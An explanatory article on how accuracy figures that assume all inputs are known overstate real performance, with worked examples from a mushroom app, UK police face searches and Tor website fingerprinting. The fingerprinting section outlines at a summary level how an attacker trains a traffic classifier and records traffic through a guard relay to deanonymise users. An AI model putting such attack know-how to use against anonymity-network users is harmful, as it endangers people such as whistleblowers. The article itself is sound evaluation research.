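# Accuracy claims that hold only for known inputs: the closed-world assumption in AI evaluation

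## What a conditional accuracy claim says and what it leaves open

A conditional accuracy claim is a claim about how often an AI system is right on inputs that already meet some condition, such as that the person in the photograph is in the database, that the object is of a kind the system learned, or that the task is like those in the test. The people, classes, input types or tasks that an evaluation takes as given make up its *reference set*, and *conditional accuracy* is accuracy on inputs known to fall inside that set. An evaluation rests on the *closed-world assumption* when it proceeds as if nothing outside the set existed or could occur. The resulting figure can be correct and still be a poor guide to how well the system will do in use, where some inputs come from outside the set.

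Suppose a phone app can identify 300 species of wild mushroom from photographs, and it names them correctly 99% of the time. Someone then photographs a species that isn't on the app's list. If the app must choose one of its 300 names, it will be wrong, and the screen may show no sign of the error. If it can also answer "none of these", which is called *abstention*, it might do so always, sometimes or never for unlisted species. We can't tell which from the 99% figure, because the test included only listed species.

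### Where the assumption comes from

The closed-world assumption began in logic and database theory. Raymond Reiter introduced it in *On Closed World Data Bases* (1977, published as a book chapter in 1978) for programs that answer questions from a store of facts. Under this assumption, a program counts a statement as false if it cannot prove it from the stored facts.

Reiter gives the example of a table showing which of four teachers teach which of three students. If we ask who does not teach student B, ordinary logic yields no names, because the table has no entries for who does *not* teach a student. Under the closed-world assumption, the answer is the two teachers whom no entry links to B, which is the answer most people would give. The assumption also saves space. An airline's database would become unmanageable if it had to list every pair of cities the airline does not connect, so it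 lists the flights that exist, and a traveler who finds no entry for a flight from Vancouver to Toulouse concludes that there is none.

That conclusion is sound because the timetable is complete. Reiter wrote that the rule "presumes total knowledge" of the subject, and in *On Reasoning by Default* (1978) he showed how easily it fails without it. If the people who keep the flight database do not know whether Air Canada flies direct from Vancouver to Chicago, they will have no entry for the route, and the program will conclude that there is no such flight. Partial knowledge can even produce a contradiction. Suppose a database records that a flight leaves from gate 4 or gate 5, but not which. The program can prove neither, so it concludes that the flight leaves from neither gate, which contradicts the record.

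In machine learning the assumption has a slightly different form. For a classifier, which is a program that sorts inputs into classes, it means that every class that appears in use was already present in training, according to Bhatti, Karakay and colleagues (2025) in *Open Horizons*. A class missing from training is assumed never to turn up, much as a missing flight is assumed not to exist. Zhu, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Open-world Machine Learning*, write that existing studies largely rely on this assumption, which they call rather naive. Zhou (2022), in *Open-environment Machine Learning*, views it more favorably, because holding things like the set of classes fixed made hard problems tractable and led to much of the field's progress.

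### Closed-set and open-set tests

In a *closed-set test*, every input has its correct answer in the reference set. An *open-set test* also contains inputs that have no correct answer there, which the system should reject. *Recent Advances in Open Set Recognition* (Geng, Huang and Chen, 2018) stresses that an open-set classifier must both classify inputs from the classes it knows and deal with inputs from classes it does not.

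Bhatti and colleagues built such a test from a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes. They trained classifiers on six of the classes and withheld the other four until the test. They scored each test image for how unfamiliar it looked, and the classifier answered "unknown" if the score passed a threshold. When they set the threshold to reject 95% of the images from the withheld classes, the best of their twelve combinations of image network and scoring method also rejected 38% of the images from the known classes. The worst rejected 95% of them, which is no better than chance. These were ready-made networks with only a final layer trained for the task, so better results may be possible. But the results do show that rejecting unfamiliar inputs lowers a system's accuracy on the inputs it knows.

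Closed-set tests suit some applications. The US standards agency NIST, in its *Face Recognition Vendor Test* (2019), gives the example of a cruise ship whose operator has every passenger's face on file, so every search aboard should end in exactly one identity. Another example is identifying air crash victims from dental records. NIST describes real applications as "almost always" open-set and complains that too many academic benchmarks run only closed-set searches.

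### What overall accuracy can be

How much the untested part matters depends on how often unlisted mushrooms turn up. Write π for the *inside share*, the fraction of inputs in real use that fall inside the reference set. Write a for conditional accuracy, and r for the rate at which the system handles outside inputs correctly, which for the mushroom app means answering "none of these". Every input is either inside or outside, so:

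overall accuracy = πa + (1 − π)r

Suppose that 60 of every 100 mushrooms people photograph belong to listed species. With a = 0.99, the app names 59.4 of those 60 correctly on average. If it must always choose a name from its list, it gets the other 40 wrong, so r is 0 and overall accuracy is 59.4%. If it rejects all 40, r is 1 and overall accuracy is 99.4%. When nobody has measured r, overall accuracy can be anywhere between these two figures, which are πa and πa + (1 − π).

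The width of that range is 1 − π, the share of cases that nobody observed. Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, derives the same bounds for surveys with missing outcomes. Economists call this *partial identification* because the data narrow a quantity to a range but not to a single value. A larger sample reduces sampling error but does not narrow this range. With another million photographs of listed species, an evaluator could estimate a to several decimal places, but the range would still be 40 points wide.

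Manski argues that a wide range, such as this one, accurately reports what the data support. Some statisticians have found such results useless. Manski recounts that William Cochran, who had helped to propose a worst-case treatment of missing survey answers in 1954, later played it down because the resulting error figures were too large to be of use. But a wide range can also help in deciding what to do next. If a modest trial with unlisted mushrooms established that r is at least 0.5, the bottom of the range would rise to 79.4%. Adding species to the list until π reached 0.9 would give a range of 89.1% to 99.1%, provided that a stayed the same on the longer list.

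The inside share π in this calculation is often a guess. If π is known only to lie between 0.4 and 0.8, the range widens to between 39.6% and 99.6%. Also, a and r must come from the same version of the system at the same setting. A developer who measures a with "none of these" switched off, then switches it on to improve r, can no longer count on the 99%, for the reason shown in the experiment by Bhatti and colleagues.

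Conditional accuracy is still worth reporting. The inside share depends on where people use the app, and will differ between a city park and a rainforest. Conditional accuracy depends more on the app itself, so it is the better number for comparing two apps. A buyer who has only this number still needs r and some idea of π.

### How many of the positive answers are right

Somebody who has just received a name from the app has a narrower question, namely whether this name is right. Let t be the true positive rate, the share of inside inputs for which the system returns the correct positive answer, and f the false positive rate, the share of outside inputs for which it returns a positive answer anyway. Then:

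share of positive answers that are right = πt / (πt + (1 − π)f)

The top line counts the correct positives and the bottom line counts all of them. (If the app sometimes gives a listed mushroom the name of another listed species, those errors belong in the bottom line too. The formula leaves them out, which does little harm as long as they are rare.)

Medicine has long used this formula, with disease prevalence in place of π. *How to Ease the Pain of Taking a Diagnostic Point of Care Test to the Market* works through a test that detects 90% of the sick and correctly clears 80% of the healthy. In a group of 1,000 people of whom half are sick, it gives 450 correct positives and 100 false ones, so 82% of the positives are right. In a group of the same size where 5% are sick, the same test gives 45 correct positives and 190 false ones, so only 19% are right.

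The table applies both formulas to the mushroom app. The first column of results is for the case where nobody has measured r. The other two are for the case where someone has measured it and found that the app names 5% of unlisted mushrooms, and where the app answers "none of these" whenever it fails on a listed mushroom.

| Inside share π | Overall accuracy, r unmeasured | Overall accuracy, f = 5% | Names that are right, f = 5% |
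|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 89.1% to 99.1% | 98.6% | 99.4% |
| 60% | 59.4% to 99.4% | 97.4% | 96.7% |
| 10% | 9.9% to 99.9% | 95.4% | 68.8% |
| 1% | 0.99% to 99.99% | 95.0% | 16.7% |

In the bottom row, the app is right 95% of the time overall, but five of every six names it gives are wrong. Nearly all of its correct answers are "none of these" for mushrooms of species it wasn't trained on. So even a correctly reported open-set accuracy figure can mislead a user who needs the names to be right.

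Researchers often build test sets with equal numbers of positive and negative cases. *Calculating Sensitivity, Specificity, and Predictive Values for Correlated Eye Data* warns against calculating the share of positive results that are correct directly from such a sample, because its 50% prevalence comes from the study design. The remedy is to take t and f from the test set and π from the population where the system will be used. Where π is unknown, *Summarising and validating test accuracy results across multiple studies* suggests estimating it from a sample of that population.

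### Answers, inputs and tasks

So far we have considered evaluations with a closed list of answers. An evaluation can also draw its inputs from a closed source or its tasks from a closed pool, and we then have to apply the formula with a little care.

Zhou illustrates a closed answer list with a program that monitors a forest for tree diseases using sensor signals. When an invasive insect brings in a disease new to the region, the program has no label for it. Zhou argues that developers cannot list in advance a disease that nobody has imagined, and that training a model on every possible class is impossible or prohibitively expensive.

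The same forest gives an example of a closed input source. The developers build the program from signals collected in summer and then run it all year. The diseases in January may all be on the list, but the signals look different. Data are *in-distribution* if they come from the same source and process as the data used to build and test a system, and *out-of-distribution* if they don't, as with the winter signals. In this case r is the program's accuracy in winter, which a test on summer data does not measure. A forced choice does not make r zero here, because a correct answer is available and the program may still find it.

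With a closed task pool, the evaluator computes a score from a fixed list of tasks. A model that answers 90% of the questions in a benchmark has a *benchmark accuracy* of 90%. Its *generalized accuracy*, which is its estimated performance on the wider population of similar questions, may be higher or lower. In the formula, π becomes the share of real work that the pool covers, and r becomes the success rate on the rest. π is hardest to estimate in this case because nobody has a list of all the tasks that people will bring to a general-purpose model.

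An evaluation can be closed in several of these ways at once. If the mushroom app's testers used only sharp daylight photographs, they closed the input source as well as the answer list. Their result then doesn't cover blurred photographs, even of listed species.

### Two misreadings

The more common mistake is to drop the condition, so that "99% accurate on the 300 listed species" becomes "99% accurate" in a headline or sales brochure. The shorter claim is exactly true only if every mushroom that people photograph is on the list, or if the app is as accurate on unlisted mushrooms as on listed ones (r = a). Statisticians call the second assumption *missing at random*, meaning that unobserved cases behave like observed ones. Manski thinks it is credible in an ideal randomized experiment but rarely elsewhere. It is false for an app that must always pick a name from its list, because the app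 gets every unlisted mushroom wrong (r = 0).

Manski, who studies economic policy, names two habits that lead people to treat a conditional result as a general one. *Wishful extrapolation* is the use of untenable assumptions to carry a finding beyond its data, and *media overreach* is premature or exaggerated public reporting. These habits arise partly because scientists reward strong, novel findings and the public rewards simple answers. The condition can disappear without anyone lying, when a summary of a technical report repeats the accuracy figure but omits the clause that limits it.

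The other mistake is to take "not found" to mean "not there", which applies Reiter's rule to an incomplete list. Suppose the app also sounds an alarm for poisonous species and catches 99% of the poisonous mushrooms whose species are on its list. Among 1,000 mushrooms, 50 are poisonous, and 30 of those belong to listed species. Someone who relies on the 99% figure and treats the absence of an alarm as a sign of safety expects the app to miss one poisonous mushroom in a hundred, or 0.5 of these 50. It will miss about 20, nearly all of them from unlisted species, which it had no means of detecting.

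Whether a missing entry means "no" or "unknown" depends on whether the source is complete, and language models sometimes confuse the two even when the instructions state which applies. In *ClosureBench*, Belardinelli, Corradini and Leonesi (2026) gave six models from DeepSeek, Mistral and Meta short sets of facts with something left out. In one, software has passed its tests, but the record contains nothing about whether anyone approved its release. Each problem had three versions with the same facts but a different stated rule for missing ones: treat them all as unknown, treat them all as false, or treat them as false only for the kinds of fact that the prompt declared complete. The models' overall accuracy ranged from 71% to nearly 100%. On problems where the rule changes the answer, they got all three versions right between 18% and 99% of the time.

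In much of the error, models cautiously answered "unknown" although the prompt had declared the record complete. Two of the six models also made the opposite, more dangerous error. Under the third rule, when a missing fact was of a kind that the prompt had not declared complete, Mistral Small correctly answered "unknown" only 31% of the time and Llama 4 Scout 52%. The other four models were right every time.

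## Police face searches: accuracy when the suspect is in the database

Police who have a photograph of an unknown suspect can compare it with a database of faces. In the UK the database holds custody images, which are photographs of people detained at police stations, so a suspect the police have never detained won't be in it. The people in the database are the reference set for the search.

### How a search works

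In a *one-to-many search*, software compares one photograph, the *probe*, with every photograph in a database, the *gallery*. It first locates the face in the probe and lines it up in a standard position. A neural network then turns the face into a *template*, a list of several hundred numbers, designed so that two photographs of the same person produce similar lists. The software has already made a template of every gallery photograph. It computes a similarity score between the probe's template and each of these, then ranks the gallery from highest score to lowest.

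Some photograph always comes first in such a ranking. If the suspect isn't in the gallery, the top photograph will show whoever the software scores as most similar to the suspect, and you can't tell from its rank alone that it shows someone else. The software can return an empty result only if the operator sets a *threshold*, a minimum score that a photograph must reach to be returned.

NIST tests software both ways, and calls a search without a threshold "investigation" and one with a threshold "identification". Patrick Grother, who works on these tests, explained in a talk to computer scientists, *Face Recognition* (2026), that people review the candidates in investigation. In identification, also called "lights out", the system itself determines that it has found the right person.

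A search is *mated* if the person in the probe has a photograph in the gallery, and *non-mated* if not. The *true positive identification rate* (TPIR) is the share of mated searches that return the right person. The *false positive identification rate* (FPIR) is the share of non-mated searches that return anyone. Without a threshold, every search returns someone, so the FPIR is 100% however good the software is. A closed-set test has no non-mated searches, so it can't measure FPIR. NIST ran such a test in 2010 with a gallery of 1.6 million, and Phillips's *Challenges in Forensic Face Recognition* describes the design as "All probes in gallery".

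### The test of the UK police algorithm

British police forces and other agencies run about 25,000 face searches a month on the Police National Database, which holds some 19 million custody images. These figures come from the Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of a test of the search software, an algorithm made by Cognitec. The National Physical Laboratory, the UK's measurement institute, carried out the test for the Home Office and reports the full results in *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025).

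The testers had photographs of 401 volunteers from acting agencies and the police cadets. The gallery contained about 180,000 images, nearly all real custody photographs, split equally among Asian, Black and White men and women. The testers added a custody-style photograph of the volunteer in the probe to the gallery for 3,513 mated searches and left it out for 3,914 non-mated searches.

With no threshold, the right person came first in 3,510 of the mated searches, or 99.91%. In two of the other three searches, the right person came second, and in the third, the software could not process the photograph. The table shows how both rates fell as the threshold rose.

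| Threshold | TPIR | FPIR |
|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 32.6% |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 13.1% |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 2.7% |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0.2% |
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0.0% |

A higher threshold removes false positives at the cost of some true ones. (The 0.0% in the bottom row means that the testers saw no false positives. As the searches involved only 401 people, a true rate of a few tenths of a percent would not be surprising.)

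The false positive rate varied widely by race and sex. At a threshold of 0.80, the FPIR was 0.04% for White volunteers, 4.0% for Asian volunteers and 5.5% for Black volunteers. It was 3.8% for women and 1.5% for men. Black women had the highest rate, 9.9%, compared with 0.4% for Black men and 0.1% for White women. At a threshold of 0.70, the rate was 71.6% for Black women and 8.4% for White men.

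A false positive harms the person in the gallery whom the software returns, not the volunteer in the probe. The two are usually of the same sex and ethnicity. The National Physical Laboratory therefore estimated the sex and ethnicity of the people falsely returned if the probes had the same demographic mix as people arrested in England and Wales. Black women made up about 1% of those arrested but would be 9% of the top false candidates at 0.70. For Asian men the figures were 7% and 27%, and for White men 69% and 29%.

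### What "over 99%" covers

The Home Office published its summary in December 2025 alongside the full report. It wrote that, at the setting police use, the algorithm would return a match in over 99% of searches "if the true match to the probe was in the gallery". The summary includes that condition but gives no false positive identification rate (FPIR) or any other figure for searches in which the true match is absent. The Home Office wrote only one thing about wrong results, which was that "in a limited set of circumstances" the algorithm is more likely to include some demographic groups incorrectly.

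The Home Office also did not say which threshold the police use. We can infer a range from the table, though the Home Office has not confirmed it. Thresholds of 0.85 and 0.90 are too high, because their TPIR is below 99%. Thresholds of 0.75 and 0.70 fit, as does having no threshold, and 0.80 fits if its exact TPIR was slightly above 99.0%. The FPIR across the settings that fit runs from 2.7% to 100%, so a reader who knows only the "over 99%" figure can't tell whether the software returns a stranger in one out of 37 non-mated searches or in all of them.

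### A thousand searches

Suppose police run 1,000 searches, the suspect is in the gallery in 100 of them, and the software does as well as it did in the test. The 10% share is invented, because the Home Office gave no figure for the real one.

At a threshold of 0.80, the system finds the right person in 99 of the 100 mated searches, where the suspect is in the database, and returns a stranger in about 24 of the 900 non-mated ones. About 80% of the searches that return anyone therefore include the right person. At 0.70, it finds the right person in nearly all the mated searches but returns strangers in 293 of the non-mated ones, so the share falls to about 25%. With no threshold, every search returns somebody, and 10% of the results include the right person.

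Lowering the threshold from 0.80 to 0.70 raises TPIR from 99.0% to 99.8% but makes false results twelve times as common. Someone who sees only the TPIR would think the lower threshold was slightly better.

The next table applies the formula for the share of positive answers that are right to other inside shares.

| Threshold | 10% of searches mated | 50% mated | 99% mated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 80% | 97% | 99.97% |
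| 0.75 | 46% | 88% | 99.9% |
| 0.70 | 25% | 75% | 99.7% |
| None | 10% | 50% | 99% |

One limit of the example is that the test balanced its probes by sex and ethnicity. The laboratory calculated that with the mix found among people arrested, 13% of non-mated searches at 0.70 would return somebody, instead of about a third. In the example, that would raise the share of results containing the right person from 25% to 46%. But the balanced gallery probably has a smaller proportion of White men than the police database, so the test may understate how often White men have a lookalike in that database.

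Photo quality is another limit. The volunteers' photographs were in focus, with about 200 pixels between the eyes, but police often have only a frame from a security or doorbell camera.

The real gallery is also about a hundred times larger, which gives each suspect many more potential lookalikes. If every gallery photograph had the same small, independent chance of scoring above 0.80, an FPIR of 2.7% against 180,000 photographs would become 94% against 19 million. This crude estimate is probably too high, because false positives cluster on certain faces. In the test, for example, White volunteers had almost none at 0.80. But there is no reason to expect the FPIR in real use to be as low as the one in the table.

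A large gallery reduces accuracy much less in mated searches, where the person is in the gallery, than in searches for people who are not. NIST found that with good portraits and a gallery of 12 million people, the best algorithms failed to rank the right person first in about 0.1% of mated searches.

### The dispute over the threshold

The police briefly raised the threshold. Wilding and Boffey, in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, reported on documents from the National Police Chiefs' Council, which coordinates the forces. Police chiefs learned of the bias in September 2024, and the council ordered a higher threshold, at which the bias was much smaller. It reversed the order the following month, after forces complained about getting fewer investigative leads. The share of searches that produced a potential match had fallen from 56% to 14%. The Home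 Office and the council refused to tell the reporters which threshold is now in use.

The fall shows that three-quarters of the searches that used to produce a potential match had no candidate scoring above the new threshold, but not how many of the lost matches were correct.

If the software performed on police photographs as it did in the test, most of the results at the old threshold were false. Suppose the higher threshold was 0.90, where the test found no false positives. The 14% of searches that still gave a result were all correct. With a TPIR of 91.9%, this implies that about 15% of all searches were mated. Mated searches could therefore account for at most 15 of every 56 results at the old threshold, and the other 41 contained only strangers. A higher threshold of 0.85 or 0.80 gives a similar answer.

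But the software may do much worse on police photographs. In *Rank-1 Identity Consensus Predicts Gallery Enrollment in 1:N Face Matching*, Pangelinan, Bhatta and colleagues (2026) set a threshold using good photographs, then applied it to the same photographs at very low resolution, with about 5 pixels between the eyes. The threshold let through at least 98.9% of the true matches on the good photographs but less than 2% on the degraded ones. The study used a different algorithm from the one the police use, and the degradation was artificial and severe. Still, if many police probes are poor, the higher threshold may have discarded many genuine matches, and the forces had reason to complain.

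To find out, police would have to follow up a sample of the results that appear only at the lower threshold and record how many turn out to be the right person.

### Relying on people to catch the errors

The Home Office can point out that the algorithm only supplies leads. A trained operator reviews the candidates and passes any apparent match to an investigating officer, who must look for other evidence before acting. For this purpose a high TPIR matters most, because people can discard a wrong candidate but can't recover a suspect whom the software never showed them. A Home Office spokesperson told Wilding and Boffey that there is "human involvement in every step of the process". The police documents recorded no wrongful arrests from these searches as of November 2025, but nobody knows how many people officers have questioned because of a false match.

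The strength of this defense depends on how well people check the results. The Home Office asked the police inspectorate for England and Wales to look into this, and the inspectors reported in November 2026. Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026) relays the Guardian's account of their findings. Some investigators did not know that a search result is intelligence, not evidence. Some did too little to corroborate a potential match before acting on it, and in a few cases officers took inappropriate action because they relied too heavily on the results. Users had also submitted probe images that were blurred or showed several faces.

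The software selects people because they resemble the suspect, so checking the resemblance again, however carefully, is not an independent test. Argueta, Bowyer and colleagues (2026) studied this with witnesses in *What Happens to Accuracy When Photo Lineups Contain Non-Mated Rank-One Images*. In the US, police sometimes put the person a search returned into a photo lineup with photos of people they know to be innocent. If the witness picks the person from the search, an arrest may follow.

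In the experiment, 104 students each learned the faces of six men from photographs and, after each face, looked for that man in a lineup of six. In most of the lineups, he was replaced by the top-ranked stranger from a search of a gallery of 500, 5,000 or 24,000 images. The students picked this stranger 8% of the time with the smallest gallery, 9% with the middle one and 20% with the largest. When they picked anyone from a lineup, they were more confident with the largest gallery than with the middle one, but the difference in confidence between the largest and smallest galleries was not statistically significant.

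The comparison is imperfect because the study tested the largest gallery in a second phase, with two different suspects. But the explanation is plausible. A larger gallery contains a closer lookalike, while the other five faces in the lineup stay the same. A gallery of 24,000 images is also tiny by police standards. An Indiana law that took effect in 2026 addresses the problem by barring police from holding a lineup after a face search unless they have other evidence against the suspect.

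As the other part of its reply, the Home Office said in December 2025 that it had bought a new algorithm that can run "with no significant demographic variation in performance", and that operational testing would begin early in 2026. According to Bot Mutiny, inspectors still found in November 2026 that the algorithm in use was more likely to wrongly flag people from ethnic minorities. This suggests, but doesn't prove, that it was still the old software. That same month, the Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026) announced new legislation and an independent watchdog.

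### A score is not a probability

People who review search results may also misread the similarity score. A score of 0.80 doesn't mean there is an 80% chance that the two photographs show the same person, because each developer chooses its own scale. Grother used four algorithms to compare two photographs of John Lennon taken about five years apart. Two algorithms found strong matches, with scores of 6,803.72 and 0.4118. The other two failed to match the photographs, with scores of 2,521 and 0.562.

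Even on a single scale, a score can't be turned into a probability without knowing how likely the suspect was to be in the gallery. In the example of 1,000 searches, it was a coincidence that 80% of the results at the 0.80 threshold were right. If the suspect had been in the gallery in half of the searches, 97% of the results at the same threshold would have been right.

Robert Dillon's lawsuit, filed in the US in June 2026, alleges this kind of misreading. Dillon claims that police treated the software's similarity score as the probability that Dillon was the man they wanted. Argueta and colleagues list Dillon among the people whom police wrongfully arrested after a face search and a witness's mistaken choice from a photo lineup.

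### When the person is in the gallery

In airport boarding, by contrast, the gallery can consist of the passengers booked on the flight, and nearly everyone at the gate is one of them. If 99% of the people at the gate are in the gallery, 99.7% of the non-empty results are right even at the 0.70 threshold, as the second table shows. The real figure should be higher because a gallery of a few hundred passengers contains few lookalikes. A passenger whom the software misses can show a passport, so TPIR is a reasonable headline figure for speeding up boarding. If the gate must also stop people traveling on someone else's ticket, the FPIR matters again, however rare such people are, because their searches are non-mated.

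In the same talk, Grother put the question "How accurate is face recognition?" and answered that a face search will succeed 100% of the time if five conditions hold:

- the police or other user has a recent, leading algorithm;
- the person has a photograph in the database;
- that photograph is no more than a certain number of years old;
- nobody has manipulated the image;
- the image has only limited quality problems.

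Grother then added caveats about twins, covered faces, deliberate attacks, demographic differences and the details of the application. The list is a good model for reporting a conditional result because a user can check which conditions apply. An airline can be fairly sure that a passenger is in the database, but a detective usually can't be sure that a suspect is, since the search is partly meant to find that out.

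A poor photograph also affects non-mated searches. Grother showed that a face of 32 by 24 pixels can get a high similarity score against a stranger. But in the experiment by Pangelinan and colleagues, low resolution reduced the scores so much that practically all strangers fell below the threshold, along with the true matches. The effect seems to depend on the algorithm and on how bad the photograph is, so a user can't assume that poor photographs make false matches less likely.

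### Detecting that someone is not in the gallery

A threshold uses only the top score. Researchers at the University of Notre Dame and the Florida Institute of Technology have tried to tell whether the person is in the gallery by using more information from the search.

One method relies on many people having several photographs in a police gallery. If the top candidate is the suspect, that person's other photographs should also rank near the top. If the top candidate is a stranger, the match may be due to chance similarities in lighting, expression or facial hair, and the stranger's other photographs should rank much lower. Bhatta, Dhakal and colleagues (2025), in *Are you In or Out (of gallery)?*, trained a small neural network to judge whether the suspect was in the gallery from the ranks of three further photographs of the top candidate. The suspect was in the gallery in half of their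 test searches. On good photographs of Black men, the network was right 97.7% of the time, compared with 71.4% for a threshold. With low-resolution probes, it was right 93.3% of the time.

The gap between the network and the threshold is probably exaggerated. Bhatta and colleagues set a very strict threshold, aiming for one false positive in 10,000 non-mated searches, and such a threshold rejects many true matches. Pangelinan and colleagues later used the same face-recognition model and photographs from the same collection, and found that a threshold set for equal error rates was right more than 99% of the time on good photographs. Bhatta and colleagues also trained a separate network for each demographic group and each type of photo damage, so police would need to know which one to use. The method does not work if the top candidate has only one photograph in the gallery.

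Pangelinan and colleagues tested another method, which needs no extra photographs or threshold. They ran each search with ten versions of a face-recognition model, trained on the same data from different random starting points. If all ten put the same person first, the method classifies the suspect as being in the gallery. The idea is that the models will all put the suspect first if the suspect is in the gallery, but will otherwise put different strangers first.

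With good photographs, the method accepted at least 99.9% of mated searches and rejected 92% to 94% of non-mated ones. With the worst photographs, it rejected 97% to 98% of non-mated searches but accepted only 28% to 46% of mated ones. So when the photograph is poor, the method often misses a suspect but seldom names a stranger. It is unknown whether this would hold in a police database, because the largest gallery in the experiment had about 13,000 people, all of them Black men. A gallery of millions may more often contain a lookalike so close that all ten models choose the same stranger.

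Pangelinan and colleagues also report that when the method accepts a search, it returns the correct person 97% to 100% of the time. This figure can only refer to mated searches, in which the person is in the database. With good photographs, the method accepts nearly all mated searches and about 6% of non-mated ones. If the two kinds are equally common, at most 94% of the accepted results can be right. In the example of 1,000 searches, where only 10% are mated, the method accepts about 100 mated searches and 55 non-mated ones, so about 65% of the accepted results are right.

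## Identifying websites and authors from anonymous data

Website fingerprinting is a way to identify which website someone is visiting from the pattern of their encrypted traffic. As in a face search, software compares a sample from an unknown source with samples from known ones, and the true source may not be among them. Researchers call their closed-set tests "closed-world" and their open-set tests "open-world". They often run both, which shows how much of a score depends on the closed-world assumption.

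### How traffic gives a website away

Most of this research concerns Tor, a network for browsing the web anonymously. Tor encrypts a user's traffic and passes it through three volunteer-run computers called relays, so that no single relay can link the user to the website they are visiting. The first relay, called the guard, can identify the user, and the last, called the exit, can identify the website.

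Tor also cuts traffic into cells of equal size, but an observer can still see how many cells travel in each direction, in what order and when. A page full of photographs produces long runs of incoming cells, while a short page of text produces only a few. An attacker chooses some pages to monitor, visits each many times through Tor, and trains a classifier on recordings of the cells. The attacker then records the victim's traffic, perhaps by running a guard relay, and uses the classifier to pick the page whose pattern fits best.

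In a closed-world test, every visit goes to a page on the attacker's list. The Tor Project's *A Critique of Website Traffic Fingerprinting Attacks* explains that this is meant to simulate people who use Tor only to view a small set of censored pages. The test is easier than real use because the classifier only has to tell the listed pages apart. If only one of 100 listed pages is three megabytes, its size identifies it, but a huge number of pages on the web are about that size.

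### High scores and an early critique

Closed-world scores rose quickly. In its history of the field, *Attack Smarter* (Yuan, Zou and Cheng, 2025) reports an accuracy of 3% on 775 sites in 2009, 96.3% on 900 sites in 2018 and 98.4% on 95 sites in 2019.

Some researchers doubted early on that such scores would carry over to real use. In *A Critical Evaluation of Website Fingerprinting Attacks*, Juarez, Afroz and colleagues (2014) tested existing classifiers while breaking the tests' assumptions one at a time. Lengthening the list from 16 homepages to 100 cut the accuracy of the best of four classifiers from 73% to 48%. When a second page was loading in the background, its accuracy on the 100 homepages was 6%. Another classifier, trained on traffic recorded in Leuven, fell from 67% to 9% on traffic recorded in New York. Every page in these experiments was still on the list, so the failures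 came from a closed source of inputs.

Juarez and colleagues then ran an open-world test in which the attacker monitored the homepages of Google, Facebook, Wikipedia and Twitter, and the test included visits to almost 35,000 other pages. The classifier detected 80% of the monitored visits and raised a false alarm on 2.6% of the other visits. Its overall accuracy was above 90%, but the share of alarms that are correct depends on how often people visit the monitored pages.

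To estimate this, they used the browsing logs of 80 paid volunteers. The four homepages made up 3.5% of the volunteers' visits, and at that rate 53% of alarms would be right. For four less popular pages, with 0.5% of visits, the figure is 13%. (The paper prints "0.13%", apparently a slip for 0.13, since its own error rates give 13%.)

Juarez and colleagues also tried rejecting answers below a confidence threshold, a remedy from research on identifying authors by their writing style. In the open-world test, this cut false alarms from 647 to 235 without losing correct detections. On pages that one of the volunteers had visited, it cut wrong answers from 344 to 32, but also cut correct ones from 56 to about 27.

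### Tests on real Tor traffic

Researchers usually record traffic from their own automated browsers, because they need to know which website each visit went to. *A Measurement of Genuine Tor Traces for Realistic Website Fingerprinting* (Jansen, Wails and Johnson, 2024) notes that the field has relied almost entirely on such data despite evidence that it misrepresents real use.

Cherubin, Jansen and Troncoso (2022), in *Online Website Fingerprinting*, were able to test on real visits by running an exit relay, which can see the website but not the user. They replaced site names with irreversible codes. In one week of July 2020, they observed 3.9 million visits to 671,149 websites. An attacker monitoring five popular sites could exceed 95% accuracy, but accuracy was below 80% with 25 sites and below 60% with 100. They suggest that as the list of monitored sites grows, some unlisted site is more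 likely to resemble one on the list.

Even these averages can overstate how well the attack works. In a sample of sites of varying popularity, average accuracy was around 60%, yet for 262 of the 307 sites the attack missed more than three-quarters of the visits. The average was high largely because the attack recognized almost all of the more than 15,000 visits to a single site. Cherubin and colleagues suspect that these visits were Tor Browser checking for updates, which no attacker would need to spy on.

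They concluded that attacks on more than a small set of sites are probably infeasible. Shadbeh, Khajavi and Wang (2026), in *Reality Check for Tor Website Fingerprinting in the Open World*, dispute this. An attacker who trains on traffic from an exit relay can see only each site's domain, and so must group all of the site's pages together, however different their traffic. They argue that a real attacker would avoid this problem by training on visits to the exact pages of interest. They trained their attacks this way and used real traffic from a guard relay as the unmonitored visits. When one visit in 11 went to a monitored page, their best attack detected 92.2% of the monitored visits, and 95.6% of its alarms were correct.

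The two studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest. In the main experiments by Cherubin and colleagues, real users made the visits to monitored sites. Shadbeh and colleagues used automated browsers for those visits, and only the traffic to unmonitored sites came from real users. Their study is therefore good evidence that ordinary Tor traffic seldom causes false alarms, but weaker evidence about how many real visits to monitored sites an attacker would detect.

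### A rarely visited page

One visit in 11 is a lot for a page an attacker might care about, such as a whistleblower's blog. Suppose instead that there are 1,000 other visits for every visit to a monitored page.

We can roughly estimate from the published figures how the attack by Shadbeh and colleagues would perform if monitored visits were rarer. For every 1,000 monitored visits and 10,000 others, it gives 922 correct alarms and about 42 wrong ones. If all 42 came from the 10,000 other visits, the false positive rate is 0.42%. At that rate, 100 monitored visits and 100,000 others would produce 92 correct alarms and about 424 false ones, so only 18% of the alarms would be right.

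The 18% figure is the worst case. Some of the 42 errors may have been visits to one monitored page that the classifier mistook for another, and the number of such errors doesn't grow with other traffic. If all 42 were of this kind, 95.6% of alarms would still be right. Based on the headline figures alone, the share of correct alarms could be anywhere from 18% to 95.6%.

An attacker can also use a stricter threshold. Wang's 2020 paper, *High Precision Open-World Website Fingerprinting*, tested this at the same ratio of 1,000 to 1. At best, 14% of the alarms from earlier attacks were right. Wang, who also worked on the 2026 study, adjusted the classifiers to name a page only when they were nearly certain, and at least 86% of the best classifier's alarms were then right. The adjusted classifiers missed more visits, and Wang allowed the detection rate to fall as low as 20%. The data came from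 automated visits on one machine at a university, so the result may not hold for the more varied traffic of real Tor users.

### Withholding a whole kind of traffic

A classifier may also encounter a kind of activity that was absent from its training data. Saleem, Islam and Islam (2026) studied this in *Open-World Darknet Traffic Recognition Under Leave-One-Service-Out Evaluation*, using classifiers that sort traffic into services such as email, chat and video. They withheld one service from training, added its traffic to the test, and repeated this for each service.

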